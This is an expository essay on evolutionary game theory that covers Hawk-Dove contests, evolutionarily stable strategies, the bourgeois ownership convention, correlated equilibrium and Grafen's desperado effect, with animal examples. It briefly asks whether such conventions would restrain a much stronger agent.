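# Ownership conventions in contests, and whether they can restrain a stronger agent

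## Contests, payoffs and evolutionary stability

Many disputes over a territory, a mate or a piece of food end without a fight because one party already holds the thing and the other gives way. The standard example is the speckled wood butterfly. In the summer of 1976 the zoologist Nick Davies watched the males in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, where each kept to a patch of sunlight on the woodland floor and waited for females. When a second male flew into the patch, the two spiralled around each other for a few seconds and the newcomer left. In an interview with Sridhar (2018), *Revisiting Davies 1978*, Davies recalled that the intruders seemed almost apologetic. But they did want the patches. Whenever Davies removed an owner, another male moved in.

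Biologists still disagree about why the newcomer leaves. Males that hold sunspots may be better fighters, so that challenging them would waste effort. Davies himself now suspects that ownership usually goes with some real difference of that kind, and *Residency effects in animal contests* (Kemp and Wiklund, 2004) describes the butterfly evidence as controversial. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) argues that ownership can settle a dispute even when it is unrelated to strength, as long as the rest of the population follows the same convention. The strategy of fighting as owner and giving way as intruder later became known as "bourgeois".

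If they are right, it matters a good deal whether such deference would survive when the newcomer is far stronger than the owner. Butterflies in a wood are fairly evenly matched, but human groups often have not been, and an artificial agent might one day be much stronger than the people whose property it comes across. The answer depends on what each side stands to gain or lose by fighting, and the usual way to work that out is a small game biologists devised in the 1970s.

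### The Hawk-Dove game

The game grew out of a puzzle about why animals hold back in fights. An animal that wins fights gets mates and territory, so natural selection ought to produce the deadliest possible fighters. Yet *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) points out that males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs, and that mule deer crash antlers furiously but hold off when an opponent turns and exposes its flank. The accepted explanation was that deadly fighting would harm the species. Maynard Smith and Price distrusted it because it needs selection between whole groups, which they thought effective only in rather special circumstances. They looked for a reason why restraint benefits the individual animal.

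The simplest version of their answer has two strategies, Hawk (fight) and Dove (give way). Here, a contest is a dispute between two parties over one thing that both want. V is the value of winning, and C is the cost of losing a fight, which Maynard Smith and Parker call D. Each entry below is the payoff to the party whose choice is at the left.

| | Opponent fights | Opponent gives way |
|---|---|---|
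| **Fight** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Give way** | 0 | V/2 |

Two fighters are equally matched here, so each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C. The probability x that the stronger side wins a fight is therefore one half. If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter takes the whole prize and the other leaves unhurt with nothing. If neither wants to fight, they display until one leaves, and each is equally likely to be the one that stays.

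Suppose V = 4 and C = 12. In a population where everyone gives way, each party averages 2 per contest, but a lone fighter gets 4, so fighting spreads. In a population where everyone fights, each party averages −4, but a lone party that gives way gets 0, so giving way spreads. Neither rule is stable by itself. If V were larger than C, fighting would be better than giving way, even against fighters, and everyone would fight.

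### The evolutionarily stable strategy

Maynard Smith and Price wanted a strategy that can hold a population by itself, and they called it an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: one that, once nearly everyone follows it, no rare alternative can beat. The exact definition takes a few lines. Let E(I, J) be the average payoff to a party that plays I against one that plays J. Suppose nearly everyone plays I and a small fraction ε plays an alternative J. A party then meets J with probability ε and I the rest of the time, and the I-players do better than the J-players by

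(1 − ε)[E(I, I) − E(J, I)] + ε[E(I, J) − E(J, J)].

When ε is tiny the first bracket decides the matter, unless it is zero, in which case the second does. So I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, either

1. E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
2. E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

To be evolutionarily stable, a common strategy must do better against itself than any newcomer does against it. If a newcomer does equally well, the common strategy must do better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself.

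With V less than C, the only candidate left in the Hawk-Dove game is a mixture: fight with some probability P, and otherwise give way. For a mixture to last, fighting and giving way must earn the same against it, since otherwise the better of the two would take over. Fighting earns P(V − C)/2 + (1 − P)V, and giving way earns (1 − P)V/2. Set these equal and the terms cancel down to

P = V/C.

In the example P is 4/12, so a party fights one time in three. The average payoff from fighting is then ⅓ × (−4) + ⅔ × 4 = 4/3, and from giving way it is ⅔ × 2 = 4/3. If nobody fought, the average would be 2. The difference of ⅔ comes from the one contest in nine in which both parties fight. The defeated party loses 12, which averages ⅔ per party per contest.

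We still need to check that the mixture is stable. Fighting and giving way do equally well against it, so every other blend of the two does too, and condition 1 always ends in a tie. Stability therefore depends on condition 2. Suppose a newcomer J fights with a different probability Q. Against J, fighting earns (V − QC)/2 more than giving way, which equals C(P − Q)/2. Fighting is therefore better if J fights less often than the mixture, and giving way is better if J fights more often. The mixture's probability of fighting exceeds J's by P − Q (a negative number if Q is larger), so against J the mixture earns C(P − Q)²/2 more than J itself does. This is positive for every Q other than P, so the mixture is stable.

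Individual animals need not choose at random whether to fight. As Maynard Smith and Parker note, each animal might fight on a third of occasions, or a third of the animals might always fight.

Condition 2 matters in Maynard Smith and Price's 1973 paper. They simulated five strategies on a computer, with 2,000 contests for each pairing, 60 points for winning and −100 for serious injury. Hawk averaged −19.5 against other Hawks, while Mouse, which never uses dangerous tactics and runs from anyone who does, averaged 19.5 against Hawks, so Hawk was not stable. Retaliator fights harmlessly unless attacked and then hits back. They declared it an ESS because no strategy scored more against it than the 29.0 it scored against itself. However, Mouse also scored 29.0 against Retaliator, and the two strategies score the same against Mouse, since neither ever strikes first. On a strict reading, Retaliator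 therefore fails condition 2. Mouse can drift upwards in number, and by their own calculation, once it passes 7 per cent, a strategy that makes an occasional dangerous move to test its opponent replaces Retaliator as the most common type.

Whether a strategy is an ESS also depends on which alternatives the model includes, and one game can have several ESSs. Maynard Smith and Parker report that Gale and Eaves found a second stable outcome among the same five strategies, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies (who attack, but retreat if the opponent hits back). Which outcome a species reaches depends on how its ancestors behaved.

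### Three kinds of asymmetry

The Hawk-Dove game has two more equilibria, in which one party fights and the other gives way. Giving way is the best reply to a party that is certain to fight, because 0 is better than −4, and fighting is the best reply to a party that is certain to give way, because 4 is better than 2. Each pair of strategies is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither party can gain by changing its own strategy alone. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the mixture as the game's only equilibrium, which is true only if both parties have to play alike.) These equilibria avoid injuries, but two strangers with no difference between them have no way to reach one, because nothing determines which of them should fight.

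Most real contestants do differ. Maynard Smith and Parker sort the differences into three kinds.

The first is a difference in payoff, where one side has more to gain by winning or more to lose by leaving. A territory owner may have spent time exploring the ground, settling boundaries with the neighbours and building a nest. If it leaves, it loses the benefit of that work, while the interloper has nothing comparable to lose.

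Contestants can also differ in fighting ability, which biologists call resource-holding potential (RHP). It includes size, weapons and advantages of position. Maynard Smith (1989) gives the example of funnel-web spiders in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* Two spiders that dispute a web vibrate it early in the fight, which reveals which is heavier, and the lighter one retreats. Gluing a small lead weight to the lighter spider's back can make it the winner.

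Contestants often differ both in what they stand to lose and in their chance of winning a fight. A male dung fly sitting on an egg-laying female has more to lose than an attacker and is better positioned for a struggle. Although Parker had studied these flies for years, he and his co-author acknowledged in their 1976 paper that they could not explain how often or how long the males fought.

The third kind is the uncorrelated asymmetry, a difference that both parties can see and that affects neither who would win a fight nor what winning is worth. Having arrived first is the obvious candidate. Maynard Smith and Parker write that "No example can be given", because any real difference probably affects one or the other. Their closest case is an experiment by the primatologist Hans Kummer on hamadryas baboons, whose males fight over females. Kummer put a male and an unfamiliar female together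 for fifteen minutes, then let in a second male who had been watching. The second male avoided conflict. On a later day, with another female and the males' roles reversed, the other male held back. Strength cannot explain both results, since the same two males took part each time. In 1974 Maynard Smith had presented the experiment as a clear case of an asymmetry that is irrelevant to the outcome of a fight. Two years later he and Parker called it only "almost uncorrelated", reasoning that the first male has already spent energy on winning the female over and so may value her slightly more.

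Maynard Smith and Parker consider asymmetries that affect neither strength nor payoff, though such cases may not exist, because they help answer a possible objection. A critic might say that owners and intruders in some species differ too little, in strength or in what they stand to gain, to explain why intruders always leave. If an asymmetry with no effect on either can settle contests, the theory does not have to show that the difference is large enough. Maynard Smith and Parker do not claim that real differences are absent, only that a convention can work without them.

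The model shows that a convention could settle contests, but not whether a convention or a real advantage does so in any given species. Davies told Sridhar that he had been too quick to see an arbitrary rule in his own butterflies. The model also suits small differences between contestants better than large ones. A slight edge for one side barely changes the game, but an intruder who would almost certainly win has an expected payoff from fighting close to V, so the payoffs in the table no longer apply.

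### Evolved and chosen strategies

In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, Grafen (1987) defines payoffs as expected future reproductive success, up to an added constant and a change of scale. V is then the difference between an animal's prospects if it wins and its prospects if it retreats, and C is the difference between its prospects if it retreats and its prospects if it fights and loses. Both depend on more than the disputed resource itself. A territory is worth more, for instance, if losers must settle in poor habitat. Grafen adds that it is worth still more in a population that respects ownership, because the winner can expect to keep it for longer.

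The best strategy in the 1973 simulation depends on the payoff for retreating. Maynard Smith and Price noted that if retreating unhurt carried the same −100 as a serious injury, all-out fighting would become the best strategy. They had in mind a species in which an animal fights only once in its life and all its breeding depends on the result. Measured from the payoff for retreating, V is then 160 and C is zero.

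The same algebra applies to agents that choose deliberately, with payoffs measured in whatever they care about instead of offspring. Every evolutionarily stable strategy is also a Nash equilibrium, so a reasoner who knows that everyone else follows it gains nothing by departing from it. Selection and deliberate reasoning can therefore lead to the same strategy. Looking back in 1989, Maynard Smith described the relation as "natural selection replaces reason".

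Payoffs are harder to compare for people and artificial agents than for animals. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, asked how anyone could put financial reward and injury or death on one numerical scale. For animals this problem doesn't arise, at least in principle, because gains and injuries can both be measured by their effect on the number of offspring. For people, two observers could disagree about whether V < C. For an artificial agent, it is not even obvious how much harm losing a fight would do, since that depends on the agent's goals and how easily it could recover.

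Stability also means something different for deliberate agents. An ESS resists rare deviants, which natural selection weeds out over generations, but deliberate agents can all change strategy quickly or strike a bargain beforehand. Maynard Smith remarked that rational beings who had to settle disputes by outwaiting each other would agree to toss a coin, with the loser retreating at once. In the example above, a coin toss would be worth 2 to each side, compared with 4/3 at the ESS, though either side could go back on the deal.

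Maynard Smith and Parker also assume that the same individual may take different roles in different contests, such as owner and intruder, and that the genes for a strategy are independent of the genes that decide who takes which role. Following a rule can then benefit an individual on average, even if the rule leaves it worse off in half the contests. An agent that knows it will always be the stronger party, or always the one that wants what somebody else has, won't have contests in the other role to make up for those losses.

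## The bourgeois strategy and why an arbitrary cue can settle a contest

When two contestants can both see a difference between them, a strategy can specify an action for each role. If the difference is ownership, there are four simple strategies. Hawk fights in both roles, Dove in neither, bourgeois only as owner, and anti-bourgeois only as intruder. In *Asymmetric games*, Maynard Smith (1982) assumes that every contest is between one owner and one intruder, that both know their roles for certain, and that ownership is an uncorrelated asymmetry.

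### Testing the strategy

Suppose nearly everyone is bourgeois and a party is the owner in half of its contests. Its opponent gives way when the party is the owner and fights when it is the intruder. With V = 4 and C = 12 as before, a fight is worth −4 on average, and the four strategies have the following payoffs.

| Strategy, against bourgeois | As owner | As intruder | Average | General formula |
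|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 4 | 0 | 2 | V/2 |
| Hawk | 4 | −4 | 0 | (3V − C)/4 |
| Dove | 2 | 0 | 1 | V/4 |
| Anti-bourgeois | 2 | −4 | −1 | (2V − C)/4 |

Hawk does as well as bourgeois when it is the owner, because the intruder leaves in either case, but it loses 4 on average whenever it attacks an owner. Dove avoids injury, but as owner it only displays at an intruder who also only displays, so it loses the prize half the time. Bourgeois earns more against itself than any of the others earns against it, so it meets condition 1 and is an ESS. Choosing at random in either role doesn't help, since that only averages the better payoff in a column with the worse one.

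Only the comparison with Hawk depends on C. Bourgeois does better when V/2 > (3V − C)/4, which simplifies to C > V. If V > C, an intruder gains on average by attacking an owner, and everyone ends up fighting. When V = C, an intruder does equally well by attacking or leaving, and Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, points out that the game then has no ESS.

These payoffs assume that displaying carries no penalty, but the result also holds when it does. In a worked example from the College of the Holy Cross, the prize is worth 50, injury subtracts 100, and the payoffs imply that each party loses 10 when both display. Against Bourgeois, Bourgeois earns 25, Hawk 12.5 and Dove 7.5.

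Everyone also does better than at the mixed equilibrium, where the average payoff was 4/3. No population can average more than 2 in this game, because each contest has two parties and only one prize of 4. A population of Doves also averages 2, but a Hawk can invade it. A Bourgeois population averages 2 and keeps Hawks out, because its owners are willing to fight.

Once both parties can see who the owner is, the mixture is no longer stable. Every strategy, including bourgeois, earns 4/3 against it, so stability depends on condition 2. Bourgeois earns 2 against itself, while the mixture earns only 2/3 against bourgeois. A few bourgeois animals would do as well as the others in most of their contests and better when they met each other, so their numbers would grow.

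### The reverse rule

Now suppose nearly everyone is anti-bourgeois. Owners give way, intruders fight, and each individual still wins half of its contests without injury, for an average of 2. A Hawk gets 4 as intruder and −4 as owner, which averages 0. A Dove gets 2 as intruder and nothing as owner, which averages 1. The averages are the same as before with the roles exchanged, so anti-bourgeois is an ESS whenever bourgeois is.

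A lecture slide from the University of Maryland gives bourgeois as the ESS when V is less than C and concludes that arbitrary asymmetries should resolve conflicts. The conclusion is sound, but the slide compares only Hawk, Dove and bourgeois. Adding the fourth strategy gives a second ESS. (Geritz, like several other writers, calls it "paradoxical", a word Maynard Smith and Parker kept for rules by which the weaker side or the side with less to gain wins.)

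The calculation uses only the fact that one party is the owner and the other isn't. Any other visible difference would work as well, such as which party stands further north. Maynard Smith gives a possible example, suggested to him by M. Land, that doesn't involve ownership in the usual sense. Young jumping spiders defend the space around them, wherever they are. When two meet, the first to see the other turns and advances, and the one seen first retreats at once.

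The reverse rule, in which the owner gives way to the intruder, may also exist. Geritz repeats Maynard Smith's example of a social spider. Each spider has its own web and refuge hole. A spider driven out of its hole darts into another spider's web, the owner of that web darts into a third, and so on.

The two rules can't last side by side. When a bourgeois party meets an anti-bourgeois one, both fight if the bourgeois party is the owner, and both hold back if it is the intruder. Each averages −1, compared with 2 when two followers of the same rule meet. So if more than half the population follows one rule, that rule does better and spreads. Maynard Smith concluded that whichever becomes established first will continue indefinitely. The model therefore predicts that some cue will settle contests, but not which cue or which side it will favour. To explain why owners win much more often than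 intruders in nature, biologists have to add to the model.

An arbitrary cue can also settle contests without physical fighting. In a war of attrition, two parties display at each other, both spend time and energy, and whoever is prepared to go on longer wins. Without a cue, the ESS is to stay for a random length of time. On average the waiting uses up the prize's whole value, V, so the expected payoff is 0. Maynard Smith then supposed that one party sees a label A and the other a label B, and that everyone follows the rule "as A, stay until you have used up M in time and energy; as B, leave at once", where M is greater than V. Each party now averages V/2. Someone who ignores the label and always stays until they have used up some amount m below M wastes m in every contest as B. Someone who outlasts A wins V but uses up M to get it, so they lose overall. The opposite rule, under which B stays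 and A leaves, is just as stable.

The war of attrition is also vulnerable because an A that always sees its opponent leave never has to show how long it would have stayed. In *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, Parker and Rubenstein observe that both rules depend on this willingness to stay being damaging enough, even though contests at either ESS don't normally reveal it. If M drifted below V, a B would gain by staying, but natural selection would have little to act on until some B tried it.

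### Why stable rules leave nothing to chance

Both stable rules prescribe a definite action in each role, although the only stable strategy in the game without roles was a mixture. The economist Reinhard Selten proved in 1980, in a paper reprinted as *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (Selten, 1988), that if two opponents always have different roles, every ESS is pure, meaning that it specifies an action for each role rather than probabilities.

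To see why, suppose that a population in which owners fight half the time and give way half the time is stable. Owners must then get the same payoff from fighting as from giving way, as in any stable mixture. Now suppose a mutant always fights as owner but behaves like everyone else as intruder. Against the ordinary population, it gets the same payoff as the others, so condition 1 ends in a tie.

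Condition 2 compares how the mutant and the ordinary strategy do against the mutant. When a mutant owner meets another mutant, its opponent is the intruder, and mutant intruders behave just like ordinary ones. The mutant owner therefore earns the same as an ordinary owner would in its place, so condition 2 is also a tie. An ESS must do strictly better than the mutant in one of the two comparisons. Since it does not, nothing removes the mutant and the population is not stable. The same argument works for intruders, and for any probabilities.

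In the game without roles, the mixture persists because players who fight too often end up fighting each other and do worse as a result. With roles, an owner never meets another owner, so this no longer keeps the mixture stable.

Geritz turns the result into a simple test. In a game with two distinct roles, a strategy is an ESS if and only if the action it prescribes in each role is strictly better than any alternative against an opponent who follows the strategy in the other role. When V is less than C, Hawk fails because an owner who expects a fight should give way, and Dove fails because an owner who expects the intruder to give way should fight. Bourgeois and anti-bourgeois both pass the test.

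Selten's theorem holds even when a party has incomplete information about its opponent's role, but a stable strategy can be mixed if two parties can be in the same role. Maynard Smith and Parker analysed animals that judge, with some errors, whether an opponent is smaller than themselves, equal or larger. In one of their cases, where large animals always beat small ones, the stable strategy over a wide range of payoffs is to fight opponents that look smaller and give way to those that look larger. Against an opponent that looks equal, an animal should choose at random if C is between V and 8V/3. Two animals can each judge the other to be equal, which leaves them in a contest without roles.

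### The traffic light

Robert Aumann's concept of correlated equilibrium, from game theory, covers this kind of arrangement. The usual example is a traffic light. Two drivers approach a crossing from different roads. Each would rather go than stop, but if both go they crash. The light shows green to one and red to the other. The driver who sees green does best to go, expecting the other to stop, and the driver who sees red does best to stop, expecting the other to go. Neither would gain by ignoring the light, even with no police in sight, although the light has no effect on whose car is heavier or whose journey is more urgent.

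More generally, some device sends each party a signal, and the signals may be related. The parties are in a correlated equilibrium if each does best by acting on its own signal as long as the other does the same. As *Correlated equilibrium* explains, drivers who choose randomly and independently can't always coordinate this way. If each went with probability one half, both would go in a quarter of cases and both would stop in another quarter.

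In a bourgeois population, the order of arrival coordinates the animals as a traffic light coordinates drivers. Shmida and Peleg's *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* makes the connection to correlated equilibrium precise for games in which the roles don't affect payoffs. The distributions over pairs of actions that an ESS with roles can produce are exactly those of the correlated equilibria of the game without roles that treat both parties alike and make following the signal strictly best. Differences between the animals supply the signal, so no one has to design it.

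Bourgeois and anti-bourgeois produce the same pattern. If we pick one party at random from each contest, then under either rule it fights and the other gives way half the time, and the reverse happens the other half. Traffic lights would similarly work just as well if green meant "stop" and red meant "go". If we know that a population is at a correlated equilibrium, we may therefore be able to work out what its members earn, but not whether owners or intruders win.

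### What the convention requires

A difference that neither party can perceive can't guide their behaviour. If two animals differ in size and neither can tell which is larger, the difference may affect who wins a fight but not who starts one. Even a visible cue has to be easy enough to check. Geritz considers a strategy that gives up some payoff to learn its role, then fights in one role and gives way in the other. When V = 4 and C = 12, a party that doesn't look can get 1 by always giving way, while one that looks gets 2 minus the payoff it gave up. Looking is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the payoff by less than 1. Ownership is often obvious, but judging an opponent's strength may take a long display.

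The parties must also agree about who has which role. Maynard Smith and Parker treat this as separate from whether the cue predicts who would win. Two rams that can compare their horns accurately could settle disputes by horn size even if horn size were only weakly related to fighting ability. If they misjudge and each thinks its own horns are larger, they will fight.

The same thing happens when both parties believe they are the owner. Maynard Smith and Parker report an experiment that Gilbert had described to them, on swallowtail butterflies in California. The males occupy hilltops where females come to mate, and a strange male that arrives at an occupied hilltop normally retreats without a prolonged contest. Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in the dark in between. After two weeks he released both on the same day, and they fought a long, physically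 damaging contest before one withdrew. Maynard Smith and Parker describe something similar in wild hamadryas baboons. If someone removes a male from a troop, other males take over his females, and when he returns they settle ownership by fighting.

Maynard Smith and Parker saw no obvious reason why the owner of a hilltop should be stronger or have more to gain, so they thought Gilbert's result might be a case of an uncorrelated asymmetry. The same result would also be expected if two weeks on a hilltop made a male value it more, since both males had spent that time there. The experiment suggests that prior occupancy matters, but it can't show whether it matters only as a convention.

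With these payoffs, the convention is no better than the mixed equilibrium if both sides think they are the owner in one contest in nine. Such a contest is worth −4 to each on average, instead of 2, which lowers the average over all contests to 4/3. If both think they are the intruder, the average payoff is still 2, because both display and each has an even chance of the prize.

Whether a party should still act on its signal depends on how likely it thinks the other is to fight. As before, fighting is the better choice only if that probability is below V/C, or one third in the example. Utrecht University's *Expanding the solutions in game theory* describes a defective traffic light, where a driver who sees green knows only the probability that the other side has red. In a contest with these payoffs, it would be better to act on a green signal as long as the chance that the other party also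 had green was below one third.

In *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014) found that bourgeois can be stable under a wider range of conditions when intruders sometimes mistake themselves for owners.

The last requirement is that each party can be in either role. A party that is always the intruder earns 0 from every contest. With these payoffs it should still give way, because attacking would earn −4, but it doesn't benefit from the convention. A party that is the owner in a fraction w of its contests earns 4w on average, so if it is the owner less than one time in three, it would do better in the mixed population, where everyone ignores ownership and averages 4/3.

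A permanent intruder may not face the same V and C as other contestants. If it can expect to lose every future contest by following the rule, it has less to lose from an injury now, so its C is lower. Alan Grafen called the result the desperado effect.

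## Why owners win and not intruders, and those with nothing to lose

Bourgeois and anti-bourgeois are equally stable in the Hawk-Dove game, so we should find both in nature. Biologists have seen residency effects in animals from sea urchins to mammals, but *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* describes the reverse rule as "almost nonexistent in nature".

Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, collected contest studies on about ninety species. They knew of only two reports of intruders regularly attacking and owners retreating. One, by J. W. Burgess (1976), concerns *Oecobius civitas*, a social spider whose members chase each other from web to web. The other, by Fernet and Smith (1976), concerns captive goldeye, a freshwater fish.

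Neither report is strong evidence. Kokko and colleagues cite a 1998 article by Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams as a reason for caution about the spider. The usual account of the spider's behavior also starts with one that has been driven out of its hole, so it is unclear how often the chain of evictions happens in an undisturbed colony. The goldeye encounters were staged in a tank, where fish may not behave as they would in a river.

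The easiest way to explain why owners win is to assume they have some advantage in strength or payoff, but then no convention is needed. Kokko and colleagues found such an advantage even in models that seemed to have none. Mesterton-Gibbons, for example, had assumed in 1992 that owners win more than half of their fights.

### Infinite regress

Maynard Smith argued in his 1982 book that owners win because, if the whole population followed the reverse rule and let intruders win, nobody would stay in one place long enough to breed. An intruder that took a territory would become its owner, so it would have to give way to the next intruder, then find another territory and evict its owner. He called this problem "infinite regress". It does not arise for a piece of food that the winner eats on the spot, since nothing is left for the next intruder to take.

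Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt (2014), in *Bourgeois versus anti-Bourgeois*, tested this reasoning with a Hawk-Dove game in which the same two individuals have a fixed probability of meeting again after each encounter. Taking ownership and giving it up both have costs, and the resource yields its value either after each round or once at the end.

Suppose the prize is worth 4 at the end and the chance of another meeting is nine in ten, so that two individuals meet ten times on average. If both are anti-bourgeois, the resource changes hands every time. If each of them loses 0.3 at every handover, the pair loses an average of 6 in total, more than the prize is worth. A bourgeois pair would lose nothing, because the owner would stay.

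A wasteful convention can still be stable. An anti-bourgeois owner who stays faces an intruder who is certain to fight. When C is 12, the fight is worth −4 on average, whereas leaving loses only 0.3. If the owner wins, it faces the same choice at the next meeting. Everyone would be better off under the other rule, but no individual can establish it alone.

Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt found that infinite regress does not always eliminate anti-bourgeois, and they call it "no panacea". If fighting does little harm, repeated meetings can even make anti-bourgeois stable where otherwise only Hawk would be. Bourgeois can become the only stable convention once the chance of meeting again is high enough, and how high depends on how much animals lose by taking and giving up ownership. The argument is therefore most convincing for neighbours who meet often and resources that are hard to move into,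 such as a burrow.

Another model makes the rarity of the reverse rule harder to explain. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (Foley, Forber and colleagues, 2018) simulates agents that learn both how to behave and whom to visit. In each round, every agent visits one other agent and the two play a version of the Hawk-Dove game. An agent learns separately how to act as host and as visitor, and is more likely to repeat choices that have given it higher payoffs.

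When agents visited each other at random and hosts and visitors had the same payoffs, about half of the simulations ended with bourgeois and half with anti-bourgeois. When agents could learn whom to visit, anti-bourgeois was by far the most common result. This pattern held for populations from 20 to 2,000, and anti-bourgeois remained common even when the payoffs favoured owners. It arises because a host who happens to give way attracts more visitors, who then learn to be aggressive away from home.

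Foley and colleagues compare the outcome to the customs between hosts and guests, and conclude that territorial behaviour in nature is probably not mainly a matter of convention. But their hosts have much less to lose than a territory owner. A host who gives way still gets a small payoff and is still the host when the next visitor arrives, so infinite regress can't occur. The model fits visits better than it fits contests over territory, where giving way means leaving.

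Hinsch and Komdeur (2017), in *Punish the thief*, argue that if some owners are more willing to defend than others, and intruders can tell which, natural selection favours intruders that avoid the aggressive owners. Aggression then becomes more useful to owners, which makes caution more useful to intruders. This feedback can maintain ownership even when defence does almost nothing to stop a theft in progress. Because the process starts with owners who already vary in their willingness to defend, it explains how respect for ownership lasts better than it explains why owners, rather than intruders, came to win.

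### The desperado effect

The bourgeois convention may not last when a territory is worth a great deal. Grafen argued that respect for ownership can remove intruders' reason to follow the convention, because it changes both V and C.

Suppose that an owner, in a population that respects ownership, can expect 10 more offspring. An intruder that retreats can expect some smaller number r, which depends on its chance of finding a vacant territory later. If the loser of a fight always dies, it can expect none. Compared with retreating, the gain from winning, V, is then 10 − r, and the loss from being beaten, C, is r. Bourgeois is stable only if V is less than C, so r has to be more than 5, which means that an intruder that retreats must be able to expect more than half as many offspring as an owner.

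Grafen made three assumptions under which r would be far too low:

1. Territories last for some time, which makes V high where others respect ownership.
2. Reproduction requires a territory. An animal that retreats has no offspring until it finds one.
3. Vacant territories are rare. An animal that keeps retreating will therefore probably never find one, and r is close to zero.

If r is 0.2, for example, V is 9.8 and C is 0.2. An evenly matched fight gives the intruder 5 expected offspring, compared with 0.2 for retreating. The intruder may die, but it had almost no prospects anyway. As vacancies become rarer, r falls towards zero, and C falls with it. Intruders should then attack, and bourgeois is no longer an ESS, which is known as the desperado effect.

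The convention can fail even if owners are stronger than intruders. An intruder with a one in ten chance of winning can expect 1 offspring from fighting, five times what it can expect from retreating. Grafen concluded that under his three assumptions, owners have to fight to keep their territories because displaying their strength is not enough.

The intruder's prospects are so poor partly because everyone else respects ownership. Where nobody does, a loser may well win a territory later, so it has more to lose from an injury. It therefore matters whether a model treats V and C as fixed. *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* concludes that Possessor, a version of bourgeois with an adjustable chance of being the owner, is stable however scarce land is, as long as that chance isn't zero. This is correct with fixed payoffs, because the intruder compares a fight worth (V − C)/2 with a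 retreat worth 0, and the scarcity of land affects neither. On Grafen's account, scarcity lowers C until fighting is the better choice.

None of the three assumptions holds for the speckled wood butterfly. A sunspot may disappear within two hours, new ones keep forming, and some mating probably happens elsewhere. Grafen therefore thought the bourgeois strategy could well be stable in this species, although later field experiments have cast doubt on whether the butterflies follow it.

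### Size and age

The same problem can affect conventions that have nothing to do with territory. Grafen called an asymmetry divisive if respecting it creates a class of individuals that, from some point in their lives, will always be on the losing side.

If adult size is fixed and only the winners of fights reproduce, a rule that the larger animal wins means the smallest adult loses every contest for the rest of its life. It has no future reproduction to protect, so it should fight, however poor its chances.

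A young animal that gives way to older ones will be old itself if it survives, and younger animals will then give way to it. If it fights now and dies, it loses those later years, so respect for age can be stable. A rule in favour of the young can't be stable, because an old animal will never be young again and has nothing to gain by continuing to give way.

Whether ownership is divisive depends on how easily animals without a territory can find one. If the three assumptions hold, most of these animals never find one.

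### Where the convention survives

Grafen thought that ownership could still settle contests of no great importance. His example was Maynard Smith's suggestion that male lions use the bourgeois rule in disputes over females in heat. Access to females is vital to a male lion, but each dispute concerns only one. A lion that gives way will have other chances, so it still has something to lose in a fight.

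Grafen also offered a reason why biologists might see more respect for ownership than there is. An animal looking for a vacant territory has to enter territories to find out whether they are occupied, and it leaves when an owner appears. It may also test several owners before attacking the weakest. An observer who recorded many quick retreats and one serious fight might conclude that intruders almost always respect ownership, even though the retreats were part of a search that ended in an attack. Grafen distinguished respect for ownership from respect for owners. If owners hold their territories because they are good at fighting, intruders may be avoiding a strong opponent rather than following a rule.

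His way of calculating C fits the cases in which animals do fight to the death. At most one newly emerged honeybee queen can inherit the colony, and the queens kill each other even though they are probably sisters (Leimar and McNamara 2023, *Game theory in biology*). Male fig wasps fight dangerously over the females that emerge in the same fig, and a comparison across species found more severe injuries where fewer females emerge. These animals would have little or no chance to reproduce after a defeat. The examples support the claim that such animals should fight, but they don't show that any ownership convention has broken down, because the animals are not owners and intruders.

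A better test would compare the same species when vacancies are common and when they are rare. The tropical spider *Parawixia bistriata* nearly allows this comparison. Colony members spend the day together, and at sunset each builds its own web on a shared scaffold of silk. Wenseleers, Bacon and colleagues (2013), in *Bourgeois Behavior and Freeloading in the Colonial Orb Web Spider Parawixia bistriata*, watched six colonies in Brazil. When another spider came near during web building, the builder would bounce on the silk, and the other spider left in 189 of 203 cases (93%).

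About an hour after building had finished, some spiders still had no web because there was no room for more. When owners bounced at them, only 38 of 90 (42%) left. Intruders deferred less once they had nowhere else to go, as Grafen's argument would predict. The webless spiders were not significantly lighter than the owners, so a difference in strength doesn't obviously explain why intruders had left earlier.

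But they didn't become desperados, and only 2 of the 90 took over a web. Most of the others stayed at the edge and waited for prey. When the researchers put a large insect into a nearby web, a webless spider had about a 48% chance of getting some of it. Wenseleers and colleagues point out that a web lasts one night and the spiders build on many nights, so a single web is not worth the risk of death. Colony members are also thought to be siblings, which would give them another reason not to injure each other.

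### A model in which the payoffs can change

Grafen's argument explains why an intruder might be desperate, but desperation alone doesn't favour intruders over owners. An owner would be just as desperate if it lost its territory, so it should also fight harder to keep it. And if many intruders die fighting, those that remain will have less competition for vacancies, which makes waiting more attractive. To work out the combined effect, we need a model in which V and C depend on how the animals behave.

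Kokko and colleagues modeled a population of owners, who breed, and floaters, who have no territory and don't breed. All offspring start as floaters. A floater can wait for an owner to die and take the vacant territory, or it can challenge an owner it meets. The contest follows the rules of the Hawk-Dove game, and the loser of a fight may die.

The model has four inputs: the death rates of owners and floaters from causes other than fighting, the number of territories a floater inspects in a given time, and the probability that the loser of a fight dies. These inputs and the animals' strategies determine everything else, including the number of floaters, the rate at which they find vacancies and the value of a territory. An owner breeds until another animal displaces it, so the calculation also includes the costs of infinite regress.

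Full respect for ownership means that owners always defend and floaters never challenge. To see when this is stable, let K be the number of offspring an unchallenged owner produces in its lifetime. In a population of constant size, one floater replaces each owner that dies, so only one in K offspring ever gets a territory. A floater can therefore expect 1/K as many offspring as an owner.

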